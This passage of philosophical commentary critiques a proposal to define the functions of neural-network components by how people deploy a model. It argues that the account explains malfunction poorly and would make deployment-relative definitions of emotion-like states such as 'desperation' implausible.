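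A deployment function is like one of Cummins's causal-role functions, except that people's purposes determine which capacity to analyse. According to the abstract, deployment functions have two advantages. First, because the system is supposed to do something, a component that fails to make its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning, whatever its training history. Second, deployment functions suit researchers who study the insides of networks, since they mostly want to know how components affect the tasks that people now use a model for. The components of the network written by chance would have functions as soon as someone used the network to answer questions.

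This explanation of malfunction seems incomplete. If a component gets its function by contributing, then a unit that has never contributed has no function to fail at. Cummins's account has the same problem with a heart that can't pump. The word "characteristic" suggests comparing the unit with others of its type. That comparison is possible if one copy of a model becomes corrupted, because the same unit still works in the other copies. But the units in a single network may all do different jobs, so if nobody has copied the network, a faulty unit may have nothing to be compared with except its own past.

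The abstract is about what a model's states represent, and deployment functions would be a poor basis for defining emotion. If a company uses a model to write software, a "desperate" state might have the function of making the model give up on failing approaches. If a novelist uses the same model, the state's function might be to make a character's dialogue convincing. If emotions were defined by these functions, the state could stop being desperation when a different customer used the model. The definition would also imply that the hiker was never afraid, because nobody deploys the hiker.
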